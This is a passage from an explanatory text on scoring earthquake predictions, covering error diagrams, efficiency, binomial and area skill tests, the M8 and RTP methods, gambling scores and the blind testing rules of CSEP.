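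The loss formula also leaves out the harm from switching alarms on and off. People may stop trusting a warning system that switches its alarm on or off every week. If each switch adds to the loss, the best decision depends partly on whether an alarm is already running, and comparing r with a fixed threshold no longer gives the lowest loss.

### Efficiency and significance

Researchers who have no particular user in mind often summarise a point on the diagram by its efficiency:

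e = 1 − (ν + τ)

The efficiency of an alarm rule is the share of earthquakes it catches, 1 − ν, minus the share that random alarms of the same extent would catch, τ. It is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for any form of guessing, including a permanent alarm. The 20 cm rule has an efficiency of 0.35, the 10 cm rule 0.45, and the rule that counts any fall 0.2.

Maximising efficiency is the same as minimising the loss for one particular cost of a miss. When αλ equals β, the loss is β(ν + τ). A missed earthquake then costs as much as an alarm that lasts for the average interval between earthquakes, which is 100 weeks in the farmer's district. *Integrating b-Value and Background Seismicity Rate for Spatial Earthquake Forecasting* (2026), which tests alarms in the Alborz region of northern Iran, picks its thresholds by maximising efficiency and describes the result as the optimal balance between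 detection and alarm cost. That balance is optimal only for an authority whose costs satisfy αλ = β.

Molchan and Keilis-Borok also calculate how efficient a forecaster could be if she knew only the date of the last large earthquake and the distribution of intervals between earthquakes. She sounds the alarm whenever the current expected rate of earthquakes is above the long-run average. Her efficiency is 0.53 if the standard deviation of the intervals is a quarter of their mean, 0.32 if it is half, and 0.15 if it is three quarters. For segments of the San Andreas fault, the standard deviation is about 0.6 times the mean, so her efficiency could in theory be between 0.15 and 0.32. However, this assumes that she knows the true distribution, whereas seismologists at Parkfield had only five intervals from which to estimate it.

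Some seismologists prefer the probability gain, (1 − ν)/τ, which is the share of earthquakes caught divided by the share expected by chance. The gain is 8 for the 20 cm rule and 4 for the 10 cm rule, so it reverses their order. *ANADEF* (2026), which proposes a new alarm method and scores it with a Molchan diagram, notes that the gain can become extreme when τ is close to zero and the sample is small. If the farmer had sounded a single one-week alarm in 19 years and happened to catch one of the ten earthquakes, her gain would be about 100, even though she missed the other nine.

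Neither measure shows whether luck could explain the result. For a single rule, seismologists use the binomial distribution, as Zechar and Jordan (2008), in *Testing Alarm-Based Earthquake Predictions*, recommend. If the alarms carry no information, each target event has a probability τ of falling inside one. The probability of catching at least h of N independent events is then

P = Σ C(N, k) τᵏ (1 − τ)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = h to k = N

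where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k events out of N. This is how the 20 cm rule got its p-value of about 0.001. The 10 cm rule has almost the same p-value, 0.0014, so the test gives no reason to prefer either.

### Scoring the whole curve

Many methods produce a number for each place and time, such as a probability, without setting the threshold for an alarm. Zechar and Jordan call such a number an alarm function, because each threshold turns it into a different set of alarms. They score it by the area above its curve on the diagram, with both axes scaled from 0 to 1. A perfect alarm function has an area skill score of 1, and one that covers the target events only after covering everything else has a score of 0. A random alarm function has an expected score of 1/2. Joining the five points of the well example with straight lines gives a score of about 0.71.

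Zechar and Jordan (2010), in *The Area Skill Score Statistic for Evaluating Earthquake Predictability Experiments*, worked out how much the score varies by luck. As the threshold falls, a random alarm function catches the target events at random points along the τ axis. The probability that it has caught at least one of N events by alarm fraction τ is 1 − (1 − τ)ᴺ, and it catches the k-th event at τ = k/(N + 1) on average. With ten earthquakes, it would therefore catch the fourth at an average alarm fraction of 4/11, or 36%, whereas the 20 cm rule caught four with 5%. A random function's area skill score is one minus the average τ at which it catches the N events, so the score's standard deviation is 1/√(12N). For ten earthquakes this is 0.09, and about 95% of random alarm functions would score between 0.32 and 0.68. The well's score of 0.71 is just above that range.

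The area score depends on thresholds that no authority would use. Half of the diagram's width represents alarms that are on more than half of the time, and a method can gain or lose points there without becoming more or less useful. Molchan (2008), in *Space-Time Earthquake Prediction*, adds that the area is less stable than its users assume. He shows that the highest efficiency on a convex curve largely determines the area, and a few target events give an unreliable estimate of that efficiency. The whole curve contains more information than any such summary. Kagan (2007), in *On earthquake predictability measurement*, showed that the curve also determines the information score, a likelihood-based measure, and concluded that the diagram is the more informative of the two.

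Zechar and Jordan applied their score to a ten-year experiment in which Rundle and others tried to predict earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more in California. Rundle and others used pattern informatics, a method that looks for changes in the pattern of small earthquakes. It did not do significantly better than a simple map of where earthquakes had struck in the past. Neither did the official national hazard map, which also includes what geologists know about individual faults.

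### The link to ROC curves

In medicine and machine learning, researchers usually judge a yes-or-no test by its receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. This plots the hit rate, 1 − ν, against the false alarm rate, which is the share of event-free periods under alarm. The alarm fraction τ differs slightly because it includes the periods in which an event did occur. If s is the share of periods with a target event, the false alarm rate is

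F = (τ − s(1 − ν)) / (1 − s)

according to *Earthquake forecasting*. For the 20 cm rule, F is 46/990, or 4.6%, and τ is 5%. The rarer the target events, the closer the two become, and for large earthquakes the error diagram is practically a ROC curve turned upside down. The difference matters for common events. If an earthquake occurred in 30% of weeks, a perfect weekly alarm would have a false alarm rate of 0 but an alarm fraction of 0.3.

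A ROC curve cannot fully measure the trade-off between hits and false alarms, according to *Models and Measures of Statistical Physics and Sociophysics for Fracture Mechanics* (2026), a review of earthquake forecasting methods. The researcher also has to specify the forecast period, the alarm period and an independent test period.

### Alarms on a map

When a method covers many places, τ becomes a share of space and time, and someone has to decide how much each place counts. Weighting places by area can make a forecaster look skilled when she knows only where earthquakes usually happen. Suppose the western half of a region has 90% of the target earthquakes, and she keeps a permanent alarm there and never sounds one in the east. She misses 10% of the earthquakes with half of the area under alarm, so her efficiency appears to be 0.4.

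The remedy is to weight each place by its share of the expected target events. The western half then counts for 0.9, so τ = 0.9, ν = 0.1 and the efficiency is 0. Molchan proves that no other weighting puts every form of random guessing on the diagonal or lets a forecaster read the diagram as a ROC curve. Other weights can be sensible for other purposes, such as population weights for measuring how many people must live with an alarm. Weighting by expected events requires a reference model of where earthquakes occur, which the next section covers.

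The boundary of the test region also matters. Kagan (2008), in *Testing long-term earthquake forecasts*, notes that extending the region into seismically quiet areas would considerably increase a forecast's information score. Even a crude forecast can correctly predict that few earthquakes will occur there.

### The M8 algorithm

The M8 algorithm is well suited to an error diagram because it has issued yes-or-no alarms worldwide for many years. Keilis-Borok and Kossobokov designed it to predict the largest earthquakes from counts of earthquakes inside large circles. For earthquakes of magnitude 8 and above, it uses 262 overlapping circles, each with a radius of 668 km, which cover the seismic belts around the Pacific and from the Alps to the Himalayas. Every six months, the algorithm updates which circles are on alarm.

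Early tests of M8 gave mixed results. Kossobokov, Healy and Dewey (1997), in *Testing an earthquake prediction algorithm*, first applied it to the years from 1985 to mid-1991, when the outcomes were already known. It would have predicted eight of ten strong earthquakes in the test area, and random alarms did as well in only 2.87% of trials. In the forward test that followed, it had predicted five of nine by July 1995, and random alarms matched that in 53% of trials. Minster and Williams (1998), in *Systematic Global Testing of Intermediate-Term Earthquake Prediction Algorithms*, suggested drawing a ROC curve for M8 from earthquakes worldwide and comparing it with alarms scattered evenly over space and time. Molchan's argument implies that this comparison is too easy, because it also rewards a method for placing alarms where earthquakes usually occur.

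Molchan and Romashkova (2010), in *Earthquake prediction analysis*, made a fuller assessment with weights based on the expected number of target events. They worked at the same Moscow institute as Keilis-Borok, so theirs was not an outside review, but they published the list of earthquakes and the assumptions behind each estimate. In the forward test from 1992 to 2009, 18 earthquakes had magnitudes from 8.0 to just under 8.5, and ten of them struck inside alarms. Eight misses out of 18 give

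ν = 8/18 = 0.444

Their best estimate of the alarm fraction is τ = 0.325, so the efficiency is

e = 1 − (0.444 + 0.325) = 0.23

Random alarms of the same extent would have caught about 5.9 of the 18 earthquakes on average (18 × 0.325), and M8 caught 10, about four more. The binomial formula with N = 18, h = 10 and τ = 0.325 gives p = 3.7%.

That is below the usual 5% threshold, but it depends on an uncertain value of τ. To calculate τ, Molchan and Romashkova needed the expected share of the world's magnitude 8 earthquakes in each circle. Such earthquakes are too rare to count circle by circle, so they counted smaller ones and extrapolated with the Gutenberg–Richter law. Because that count was limited, they also calculated an upper limit for τ of 0.354, with 99% confidence. At that limit, the efficiency drops to 0.20 and the p-value rises to 6.4%. One more target earthquake would change the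 p-value to 3.8% if it struck inside an alarm and to 9.4% if it struck outside.

The catalogue that M8 uses listed the December 1995 earthquake near Iturup, in the Kuril Islands, at magnitude 8.0 until 1997, then revised it to 7.9. The M8 website counts the earthquake as a success, while Molchan and Romashkova leave it out as too small. Including it would give 11 hits out of 19 and lower the p-value from 6.4% to 3.8%. They estimate the uncertainty in the magnitudes at about 0.3, three times the size of the revision.

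The upper limit on the target magnitude also affects the result. M8 had none, and Molchan and Romashkova added one. They argue that the circles are the right size for earthquakes just above magnitude 8, and that magnitude 9 earthquakes would need circles comparable in size to a hemisphere. This seems reasonable, and a related version of M8 for slightly smaller earthquakes also has an upper limit. But they chose the limit when they already knew which earthquakes M8 had predicted. The table shows how much the p-value changes with this limit and with the inclusion of the earlier years.

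| Period | Target magnitudes | Caught | p with best estimate of τ | p with upper estimate of τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–2009 | 8.0 to under 8.5 | 10 of 18 | 3.7% | 6.4% |
| 1992–2009 | 8.0 to under 8.7 | 11 of 21 | 4.7% | 8.3% |
| 1985–2009 | 8.0 to under 8.5 | 12 of 20 | 2.2% | 3.8% |
| 1985–2009 | 8.0 to under 8.7 | 13 of 23 | 3.1% | 5.5% |

The p-values are lowest when the test includes the years before 1992, when M8 was not yet making predictions in real time. In the forward test, lowering the upper magnitude limit from 8.7 to 8.5 removes three earthquakes, two of which M8 had missed. Both limits exclude the great Sumatra earthquake of December 2004.

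Efficiency can depend heavily on which earthquakes are counted as targets. Molchan and Keilis-Borok cite an earlier tally for 1985 to 2003 in which M8 missed two of 11 earthquakes of about magnitude 8, which implies an efficiency of about 0.5. Molchan and Romashkova's list for the same years has 13 earthquakes, of which M8 missed five. The alarm fraction barely differs between the two, so the choice of earthquakes accounts for nearly all of the difference in efficiency.

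The binomial test also treats the 18 earthquakes as independent. Two of the misses were in the same part of the south-west Pacific, one day apart in November 2000, and two others were off the Kuril Islands within two months of each other. The test of M8 may therefore contain fewer independent trials than the calculation assumes, so the p-value could be too high or too low.

M8's developers have since reported that 30 years of real-time results rule out chance with more than 99% confidence. Molchan and Romashkova's figures support a weaker conclusion, that M8 probably does better than chance, but a handful of earthquakes could change that conclusion. Even if the skill is real, an alarm that covers a circle more than 1,300 km across and lasts at least six months is little use for planning an evacuation. They concede that it is hard to find a user for such alarms, and value the result mainly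 as evidence on whether large earthquakes are predictable at all.

### What a single point can hide

The 99% upper limit for τ covers the error from counting a limited number of earthquakes, but not the choice of how to extrapolate from small earthquakes to large ones. Molchan and Romashkova tried several magnitude scales and minimum magnitudes, with and without regional differences in the Gutenberg–Richter slope b. Their estimates of τ for the forward test ranged from about 0.30 to 0.39. With the same ten hits out of 18, the p-value would be about 2% at the lower end and 11% at the upper end.

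Much of that range comes from a few regions. Around Tonga and the Mariana Islands, b is about 1.2, compared with 0.9 to 1.0 in most other places, so small earthquakes there are unusually common relative to large ones. M8 also kept these regions under alarm more often than average. An analyst who assumes the same b everywhere will therefore expect too many large earthquakes in these regions and overestimate τ. For this reason, Molchan and Romashkova prefer estimates that use regional values of b, such as their figure of 0.325.

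Large earthquakes are too rare to give a reliable estimate of where large earthquakes occur, though some critics of M8 had proposed using only them. A catalogue of earthquakes of magnitude 7.5 or more from 1900 to 1984 has 238 in M8's test area, an average of fewer than four for each of the 65 circles that would cover it without overlapping. Weights estimated from so few events can place random guesses well below the diagonal. Molchan and Romashkova calculate that guesswork could then appear to have an efficiency of up to 0.31, which is more than M8 achieved. If the weights are estimated from about 8,500 earthquakes of magnitude 5.5 or more, the limit is 0.05.

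A single point also averages over regions. The overall efficiency is the mean of the regional efficiencies, weighted by their expected shares of target events, so a method with an efficiency of 0.46 in one half of the world and 0 in the other would have the same 0.23 as M8. M8's efficiency may also differ by region. In its forward record, it caught all three target earthquakes around Tonga and Samoa and missed both of those in Peru. Two or three events per region are too few to distinguish a real difference from luck, and the hits near Tonga are less impressive because alarms there were so frequent.

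One possible solution is to score each alarm separately and give more credit for unlikely successes. In a gambling score, the forecaster stakes points on each alarm. If the reference model gives the event a probability p, a winning stake of one point earns (1 − p)/p points, so an event with a 10% chance earns 9 points and one with a 5% chance earns 19. A forecaster who only guesses breaks even on average. *Gambling scores in earthquake prediction analysis* (Molchan and Romashkova, 2010) applied five scores of this general type to M8's forward test, counting both its alarms and the times and places without alarms. For magnitudes from 8.0 to under 8.5, the p-values ranged from about 1.5% to 4.9%, which is consistent with the 3.7% from the simple count of hits.

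However, the gambling scores depend heavily on the probability of each alarm, which is much harder to estimate than the overall alarm fraction. In one experiment, Molchan and Romashkova lowered the probability for a single successful alarm from 0.15 to 0.05 and left the rest of the record unchanged. With the payoffs described above, the p-value fell from 4.75% to 0.95%. An analyst could also change the result by dividing a large alarm into several smaller ones. Molchan and Romashkova therefore consider conclusions from the hit count and τ more reliable, even though a regional failure can go unnoticed in these two numbers.

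## What counts as success by chance?

The binomial p-values for M8 assume that target earthquakes occur independently of one another and of the alarms. But earthquakes cluster, and many prediction methods, including M8, use recent earthquakes to decide when to raise an alarm. Luen and Stark (2008), in *Testing earthquake predictions*, showed that a trivial rule can pass a common statistical test by exploiting this clustering.

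### A trivial rule that passes

The rule predicts that any earthquake of magnitude 5.5 or more, anywhere in the world, will be followed by another at least as large within 21 days and 50 km. Luen and Stark applied it to a global catalogue that lists 2,013 earthquakes of that size between 2000 and 2004. They did not count an earthquake as a success if a larger one had struck within 50 km in the previous 21 days, because that would have counted ordinary aftershocks as successes. Even so, the rule correctly predicted 85 earthquakes, or 4% of the total and 5% of those that could have counted as successes. Its alarms covered less than 0.04% of the combined area and time, based on the Earth's entire surface over the five years.

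To estimate how many successes the alarms would have by chance, Luen and Stark left the alarms and each earthquake's place and magnitude unchanged, and shuffled the earthquakes' dates. None of 1,000 shuffles produced more than 48 successes, so the p-value is below 0.001. The rule passed even on data from 2004 alone, with a minimum magnitude of 5.8, where it had seven successes and a p-value of 0.041.

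The rule passes because shuffling the dates breaks up the clusters. In the real catalogue, an earthquake is more likely soon after another one nearby, when the rule always has an alarm running. In a shuffled catalogue, the second earthquake may come three years earlier or later, while the alarm stays on its original date. Keeping the alarms fixed is also unrealistic, because the rule would have sounded them on other dates if the earthquakes had happened on other dates.

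The rule contains some information about future earthquakes, since a few earthquakes are foreshocks of larger ones, but Luen and Stark do not claim that it predicts well. Seismologists have long known about foreshocks, and a new method that passes the same test may have found nothing beyond them.

Published claims have relied on similar assumptions. In 1987 Wyss and Burford reported that they had predicted a magnitude 4.6 earthquake near Stone Canyon, California, about a year in advance, after noticing unusually few earthquakes on that part of the San Andreas fault. They put the probability of succeeding by chance below 5%. Luen and Stark point out that this figure depends on the assumption that earthquakes are spread evenly and independently over the study area, at the previous decade's average rate. They raise a similar objection to a 1999 claim that M8's results were significant "beyond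 99%".

Some researchers try to avoid the problem by deleting aftershocks from the catalogue before the test. The most common method deletes all smaller earthquakes within a set time and distance of each earthquake. This leaves fewer close pairs than a Poisson process would produce, so the usual formulas are still wrong. Several studies have also found that whether a prediction method passes the test can depend on how the researcher deletes the aftershocks.

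### Holding the earthquakes fixed

Luen and Stark recommend keeping the observed earthquakes fixed and comparing the forecaster with a simple rule. In their weather analogy, the rule predicts rain tomorrow if it rains today and a dry day otherwise, and it will be right quite often. A meteorologist who cannot do better than this rule has little to offer, even if a test against random guessing gives a very small p-value.

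The seismic equivalent is an automatic alarm that starts after every earthquake above some magnitude and covers a set time and distance. The farmer's 20 cm rule, for example, caught four of ten earthquakes with 50 weeks of alarm. An automatic alarm lasting five weeks after each of the ten earthquakes would also total at most 50 weeks. If it also caught four, there would be no reason to measure the well.

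Kagan used automatic alarms to evaluate the VAN group's earthquake predictions in Greece. Critics had complained that calculations of how often these predictions would succeed by chance ignored the clustering of earthquakes. Stark added a biased coin, so an alarm follows an earthquake only when the coin lands heads. A tester can adjust the bias to match the number of alarms the forecaster issued, then repeat the tosses to see how much the automatic score varies by luck, without assuming anything about how earthquakes occur. If the VAN predictions do no better than these alarms, the electrical signals behind them add nothing useful, since anyone with a list of recent Greek earthquakes could have issued the alarms.

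This comparison has two weaknesses. The tester has to choose the magnitude, duration and radius of the automatic alarm, and someone who tries many versions on the same earthquakes will find one that does well by luck. An automatic alarm also cannot catch the first earthquake in a cluster. A method may therefore have found something new if it catches several earthquakes that had no others before them, even if it catches fewer in total. A tester should check which earthquakes each method caught as well as how many.

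### When the reference is a map

For methods that predict where earthquakes will strike over several years, the reference model is usually a map of expected earthquake rates. The choice of map can reverse the conclusion about whether a method succeeded, as it did for pattern informatics, which Rundle and others used in California. Sachs, a physicist at the University of California, Davis, cites a report that 16 of 18 earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more between 2000 and 2005 had struck in the method's "hot spots".

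Whether that is impressive depends on how many earthquakes the hot spots would have had anyway. As a hypothetical example, if the hot spots covered 80% of the earthquakes expected from past records, random alarms covering the same share would catch 14.4 of the 18 on average, and 16 or more about 27% of the time.

Zechar and Jordan found that neither pattern informatics nor the national hazard map performed significantly better than relative intensity (RI), a smoothed map of past earthquakes. *Earthquake forecasts for the CSEP Japan experiment based on the RI algorithm* repeats the comparison with the same data and program but uses the hazard map as the reference. (CSEP is the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, an international testing programme.) Both pattern informatics and relative intensity are significantly better than this reference at the 5% level, at thresholds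 where they catch at least half of the earthquakes.

The two results are consistent because relative intensity did better than the hazard map, so it was harder to beat. The hazard map is mainly meant to estimate how strongly the ground may shake over the coming decades, so beating it at locating moderate earthquakes over ten years is a modest achievement. A developer who reported only the comparison with the hazard map would be truthful but would mislead readers about how much the method adds.

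A fair test should therefore use the best simple model available as its reference. Zechar and Jordan suggest using such tests to improve reference models step by step, which would also make it harder for new claims to pass using only what seismologists already know.

### Betting against the reference model

A reference model can also set separate odds for each alarm. In *Gambler's scores for earthquake prediction*, Zhuang proposed a gambling score for irregular predictions, such as those from a researcher who has little time to monitor a region or is still developing a method. The forecaster stakes one point on each alarm, and the reference model acts as the house. As already described, a hit on an alarm with probability p under the model earns (1 − p)/p points, and a false alarm loses the staked point.

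The forecaster can also bet that no target earthquake will occur. If correct, this bet earns only p/(1 − p) points, or about 0.05 when p is 5%, because an earthquake was already unlikely at the house's odds. *Applications of the gambling score in evaluating earthquake predictions and forecasts* (Zhuang, Zechar and colleagues, 2010) describes the score's aim as compensating forecasters for the risks they take.

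The fairness of the bet depends on the reference model. If the house assumes a Poisson process, it offers the same odds on the day after a large earthquake as on any other day, so Luen and Stark's trivial rule could win steadily. To prevent this, the house would have to calculate p from everything that happened before the alarm.

### Reverse Tracing of Precursors

In *Risk and return*, Zechar and Zhuang (2010) used the score to evaluate Reverse Tracing of Precursors (RTP), a method that Keilis-Borok, one of M8's designers, developed with colleagues. RTP first looks for a chain of neighbouring earthquakes spread over a large area, which it treats as a possible short-term precursor. It then checks the same area for longer-term changes, such as more frequent earthquakes or tighter clustering, by comparing eight measures with 64 thresholds. If the measures exceed many of these thresholds, RTP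 declares an alarm, usually for nine months.

RTP attracted international news coverage in 2003, when its developers claimed to have predicted two large earthquakes. From 2004 they emailed each alarm to a group of colleagues and kept an archive online. Zechar and Zhuang evaluated 29 alarms covering Japan, the western United States, Italy and the northern Pacific.

For each alarm they estimated p from the rate of past target earthquakes in the area, assuming a Poisson process. Alarm 2, in California, lasted 299 days in a place where the past rate was 0.0000768 per day, so

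p = 1 − e^(−0.0000768 × 299) = 2.27%

and a hit would earn about 43 points.

The outcomes of four alarms were disputable, so Zechar and Zhuang scored RTP twice, once with every doubtful case decided in its favour (the loose reading) and once with the developers held to their exact statements (the strict reading). RTP gained 84.42 points under the loose reading and lost 4.15 under the strict one.

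| Alarm | p | Points, loose reading | Points, strict reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Japan, 2003) | 29.1% | +2.43 | Left out |
| 2 (California, 2003) | 2.3% | +43.07 | Left out |
| 5 (Italy, 2004) | 17.6% | +4.69 | −1 |
| 10 (Japan, 2005) | 2.6% | +37.38 | Left out |
| 18 (Japan, 2006) | 16.2% | +5.18 | +5.18 |
| 23 (North Pacific, 2007) | 6.4% | +14.67 | +14.67 |
| The other 23 | 1% to 23% | −23 | −23 |
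| Total | | +84.42 | −4.15 |

Alarms 2 and 10 account for 80 of the 89 points of difference between the two totals. The developers announced alarm 2 in a memo to colleagues that used phrases such as "preparing for a major earthquake" but gave no time window and did not define the target earthquake. A magnitude 6.5 earthquake struck near San Simeon in December 2003, but the memo is too vague to tell whether that was the earthquake they meant.

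Alarm 10 had a clear target, but the developers declared it only after the magnitude 7.2 earthquake of 16 August 2005, because the catalogue data arrived late. Outsiders could not easily check that the calculation was fully automatic and used only data from before the earthquake. Zechar and Zhuang found the algorithm hard to reproduce from its publications, and could not readily tell whether its settings had changed during the experiment.

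The other two disputed alarms affect the total less. The developers first presented alarm 1 in July 2003, as a retrospective success for an earthquake that had struck in May. They gave no magnitude range or duration, but later claimed that the alarm had predicted the magnitude 8.0 Tokachi-oki earthquake in September. For alarm 5, they announced a target of moment magnitude 5.5 or more, although they had used a different magnitude scale to develop RTP. The earthquake inside the alarm had a moment magnitude of 5.2, below the target, but a local magnitude of 5.7.

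### What the simulation tested

Zechar and Zhuang then tested whether luck could explain these totals by simulating a million gamblers betting on the same alarms. For each alarm, a gambler bet on an earthquake with probability p and otherwise bet against one. Fewer than 0.009% of the gamblers did better than RTP under the loose reading, but nearly 94% did under the strict reading.

Molchan and Romashkova replied that this does not test whether RTP's alarms beat chance. The simulated gamblers take their places and dates from RTP's alarms and randomly turn most of those alarms into predictions of no earthquake, so the simulation shows whether cancelling alarms at random would have improved the score. To test the alarms themselves, Molchan and Romashkova would keep the alarms fixed and vary the earthquakes according to the reference model, which can give quite different results.

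In the strict result, a gambler who bet against all 26 remaining alarms would have lost two points on the two hits and gained about two points in total from the 24 false alarms. She would have roughly broken even, and beaten RTP by four points, knowing only that large earthquakes are rare.

The table of reference probabilities allows a rough version of the test that Molchan and Romashkova prefer. Under the strict reading, the values of p for the 26 alarms add up to 1.9, so about two successes would be expected by chance, and there were two. Under the loose reading, the values for the 29 alarms add up to 2.3, and six alarms succeeded. If the alarms were independent, six or more would succeed by chance about 2% of the time. This is some evidence of skill, but it is far weaker than the simulation's 0.009%, and it disappears if the disputed alarms are excluded.

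This calculation still holds the alarms fixed and treats earthquakes as a Poisson process, the approach Luen and Stark criticise. A reference model with clustering would answer part of their objection, but there would still be too few earthquakes. Molchan and Romashkova consider any statistical analysis premature for a method with so few target events and such a short record. The strict total supports their view, because a target earthquake during any one of the 24 false alarms would have made it positive.

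The odds of rare events can also be very uncertain. In the area of alarm 28, the catalogue contained no earthquakes of the target size, or even one magnitude unit smaller. Zechar and Zhuang arbitrarily assumed half an earthquake over the length of the catalogue, which gave a probability of 0.98%. The alarm was false, so the assumption did not affect RTP's score, but a hit would have earned about 101 points, more than RTP's total gain under the loose reading.

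### Betting without a house

Zechar and Zhuang (2014), in *A parimutuel gambling perspective to compare probabilistic seismicity forecasts*, later acknowledged that a single bet can dominate the score. They also found that swapping the forecaster and the house need not reverse the result. Suppose one forecaster gives an earthquake a probability of 20%, another gives it 50%, and the earthquake happens. The first forecaster bets one point, with 0.2 on an earthquake and 0.8 against it. If the second is the house, the first loses 0.6 points. If the first is the house, the second gains 1.5 points. Over a series of bets, each forecast can appear better than the other when the other is the house.

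Their alternative borrows from parimutuel betting, the system used at many racecourses, in which bettors share a common pot. Each forecast stakes one point, divided between the possible outcomes according to its probabilities. The forecasts then split the pot in proportion to what each placed on the actual outcome. The average of all the forecasts takes the place of the house. With k forecasts, no forecast can win more than k − 1 points on a bet.

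But this score can reward a forecaster for exaggerating. Suppose the true probability of an earthquake is 20%, and three forecasts give it 20%, 30% and 1%. The 1% forecast pulls their average down to 17%, which is too low, so betting more heavily on an earthquake earns more points in the long run. By Zechar and Zhuang's formula for the expected return, the correct forecast gains about 0.006 points per bet and the 30% forecast gains about 0.028.

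Statisticians call a score proper if, on average, no forecast can do better than the true probabilities. In *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, Serafini, Naylor and Werner (2021) proved that the parimutuel score, which CSEP had used to rank models, is in general improper. They advise against using it to compare several forecasts and recommend care when comparing only two. *A note on the ranking of earthquake forecasts* (2016) had already shown that the method may fail to rank the exact model correctly even with extensive data.

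### Is silence a prediction?

Fourteen earthquakes large enough to be targets struck RTP's study regions during the experiment. Seven of them, including the L'Aquila earthquake of April 2009, fell outside every alarm. RTP lost no points for these seven, because Zechar and Zhuang did not treat the absence of an alarm as a prediction that no earthquake would occur.

That choice makes some common scores useless. The R-score, for instance, is the hit rate minus the false alarm rate:

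R = a/(a + c) − b/(b + d)

Here a is the number of hits, b the number of false alarms, c the number of misses and d the number of correct silences. If silence is not a prediction, c and d are zero, so R is 1 − 1 = 0 regardless of how many alarms succeed. The miss rate is also always zero, so the error diagram measures nothing. The gambling score still works because it treats each alarm as a separate bet.

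Shi, Liu and Zhang made the opposite choice when they evaluated China's official annual predictions for 1990 to 1998. They divided the study region into 3,743 cells and treated every cell without a prediction as a prediction that no earthquake of magnitude 5 or more would strike there that year. This is reasonable if the forecasters consider the same region every year, and it lets a tester count both missed earthquakes and correct predictions of no earthquake.

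Zechar and Zhuang think the same reading would misrepresent RTP. Its alarms have irregular shapes and dates, so a tester would have to divide the remaining space and time into pieces and give each piece a probability. The size of the pieces would affect the score.

An error diagram requires less than this, however. A tester can calculate the miss rate and the alarm fraction even if the forecaster never promised that nothing would happen outside the alarms, but only if the method monitored the whole region throughout the test. RTP had defined study regions, so if it monitored them continuously, a tester could in principle place it on the diagram. Without the four earthquakes linked to disputed alarms, it caught three of ten, for a miss rate of 0.7. The tester would still have to work out what share of the expected earthquakes RTP's alarms covered.

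Ignoring silence is easier to defend for the occasional predictions Zhuang had in mind, since a silent researcher may simply not have been looking at the data. But it also lets forecasters choose their bets. Zechar and Zhuang note that someone who knows where the reference model's probabilities are too low can bet only there.

A forecaster can avoid the ambiguity by stating in advance which region and period the method covers. In M8, for example, every circle is always either on alarm or off it, so the record also includes the times when a circle is off alarm. When Molchan and Romashkova applied their gambling scores to M8's alarms alone, for target magnitudes from 8.0 to under 8.5, the p-values were between about 7% and 11%. When they also counted the times off alarm as predictions of no earthquake, the p-values fell below 5%.

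## How does CSEP run a blind test and score probabilities?

RTP's score depended on four alarms whose terms its developers had left open. CSEP tries to settle such questions before the first earthquake of a test. Participants agree on the region, the data and the statistical tests. They then submit their forecasts, or the programs that produce them, and a computer scores the forecasts. *The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability Perspective* presents this design as an answer to the controversies over earlier prediction experiments.

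The rules come from the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models (RELM) group, which seismologists formed in 2000 to improve the models behind California's hazard estimates. Its members submitted 19 forecasts for the five years from January 2006. Earlier experiments had compared a single model with a null hypothesis (Strader, Schneider and Schorlemmer, 2017, *Prospective and retrospective evaluation of five-year earthquake forecast models for California*). RELM wanted to compare many models with each other, so they all had to forecast exactly the same thing.

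### Fixing the terms

RELM's test region was California and a surrounding zone one degree wide. The group divided it into cells of 0.1 by 0.1 degrees, roughly 10 km across, and magnitudes into steps of 0.1 starting at 4.95. For each combination of cell and magnitude step, called a bin, each modeller stated how many earthquakes to expect in five years. Every earthquake belongs to exactly one bin, so nobody can claim afterwards that a forecast was close enough. Earthquakes that lie exactly on a cell boundary can still be assigned to the wrong cell. Brehmer, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts*, report slightly different scores from an earlier analysis because they corrected such errors.

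The test period is fixed, as is the region, which rules out undated alarms and overlapping versions of the same forecast. In *RELM Testing Center*, Schorlemmer and Gerstenberger distinguish five-year, one-year and one-day models. Each class has its own rules, so a model updated daily is not compared with one fixed for five years.

The earthquake data must come from an authoritative source independent of the modellers, so that they can't choose a catalogue that favours their model. The testing centre also keeps a copy of the data it used, because seismologists revise catalogues, as they did with the Iturup earthquake that M8's developers count as a success. For models that react quickly to new earthquakes, accurate data may arrive only after the important aftershocks. Jackson suggested letting such models update automatically from preliminary data, using rules written in advance, and repeating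 the evaluation later with revised data.

Thirteen of RELM's forecasts covered only mainshocks, so the testers had to remove aftershocks from the catalogue before scoring those forecasts. Different methods remove different earthquakes. Testers and modellers therefore agreed beforehand on one method, its settings and the statistical tests.

Modellers submit a five-year model as a table of numbers before the start date. They have to install one-year and one-day models in the testing centre with their source code, and the centre produces the forecasts. These rules remove two of the doubts about RTP, whose developers declared one alarm after the earthquake and whose settings outsiders could not check. A dispatcher program runs the scheduled tests, according to *Release of CSEP Testing Center Software* (2007) from the Southern California Earthquake Center (SCEC), which supported RELM and set up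 CSEP. Because the centre keeps the forecasts, the data and the code, other researchers can repeat any experiment and check the result.

Mistakes in a forecast can't be corrected once it is frozen. Modellers in Italy had until 1 July 2009 to submit long-term forecasts for a test starting on 1 August. During July the organisers sent them preliminary results, and the modellers changed six of the 18 forecasts. Werner, Zechar and colleagues (2010), in *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts*, then ran 12 of the forecasts on past earthquakes and found an error that the first check had missed. Several modellers had used moment magnitude, whereas the test used local magnitude. By the paper's conversion, a local magnitude of 4.95 corresponds to a moment magnitude of about 5.17. With a Gutenberg–Richter slope of 1, a forecast of earthquakes above moment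 magnitude 4.95 would therefore predict about 1.6 times as many earthquakes as it should. The organisers opened a second round of submissions for 1 November and received 15 revisions and two new forecasts. Without that round, some forecasts might have failed because they used the wrong magnitude scale, and researchers would have learned nothing from those failures about how earthquakes occur.

### What the test is blind to

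A CSEP test is blind only in the sense that it is prospective, meaning that modellers submit their forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes. Unlike a blind drug trial, in which patients do not know whether they are taking the drug, it does not conceal who made which forecast, and most forecasts carry their modellers' names. Modellers can also see the earthquakes as they happen, but only a program already installed in the testing centre can respond to them.

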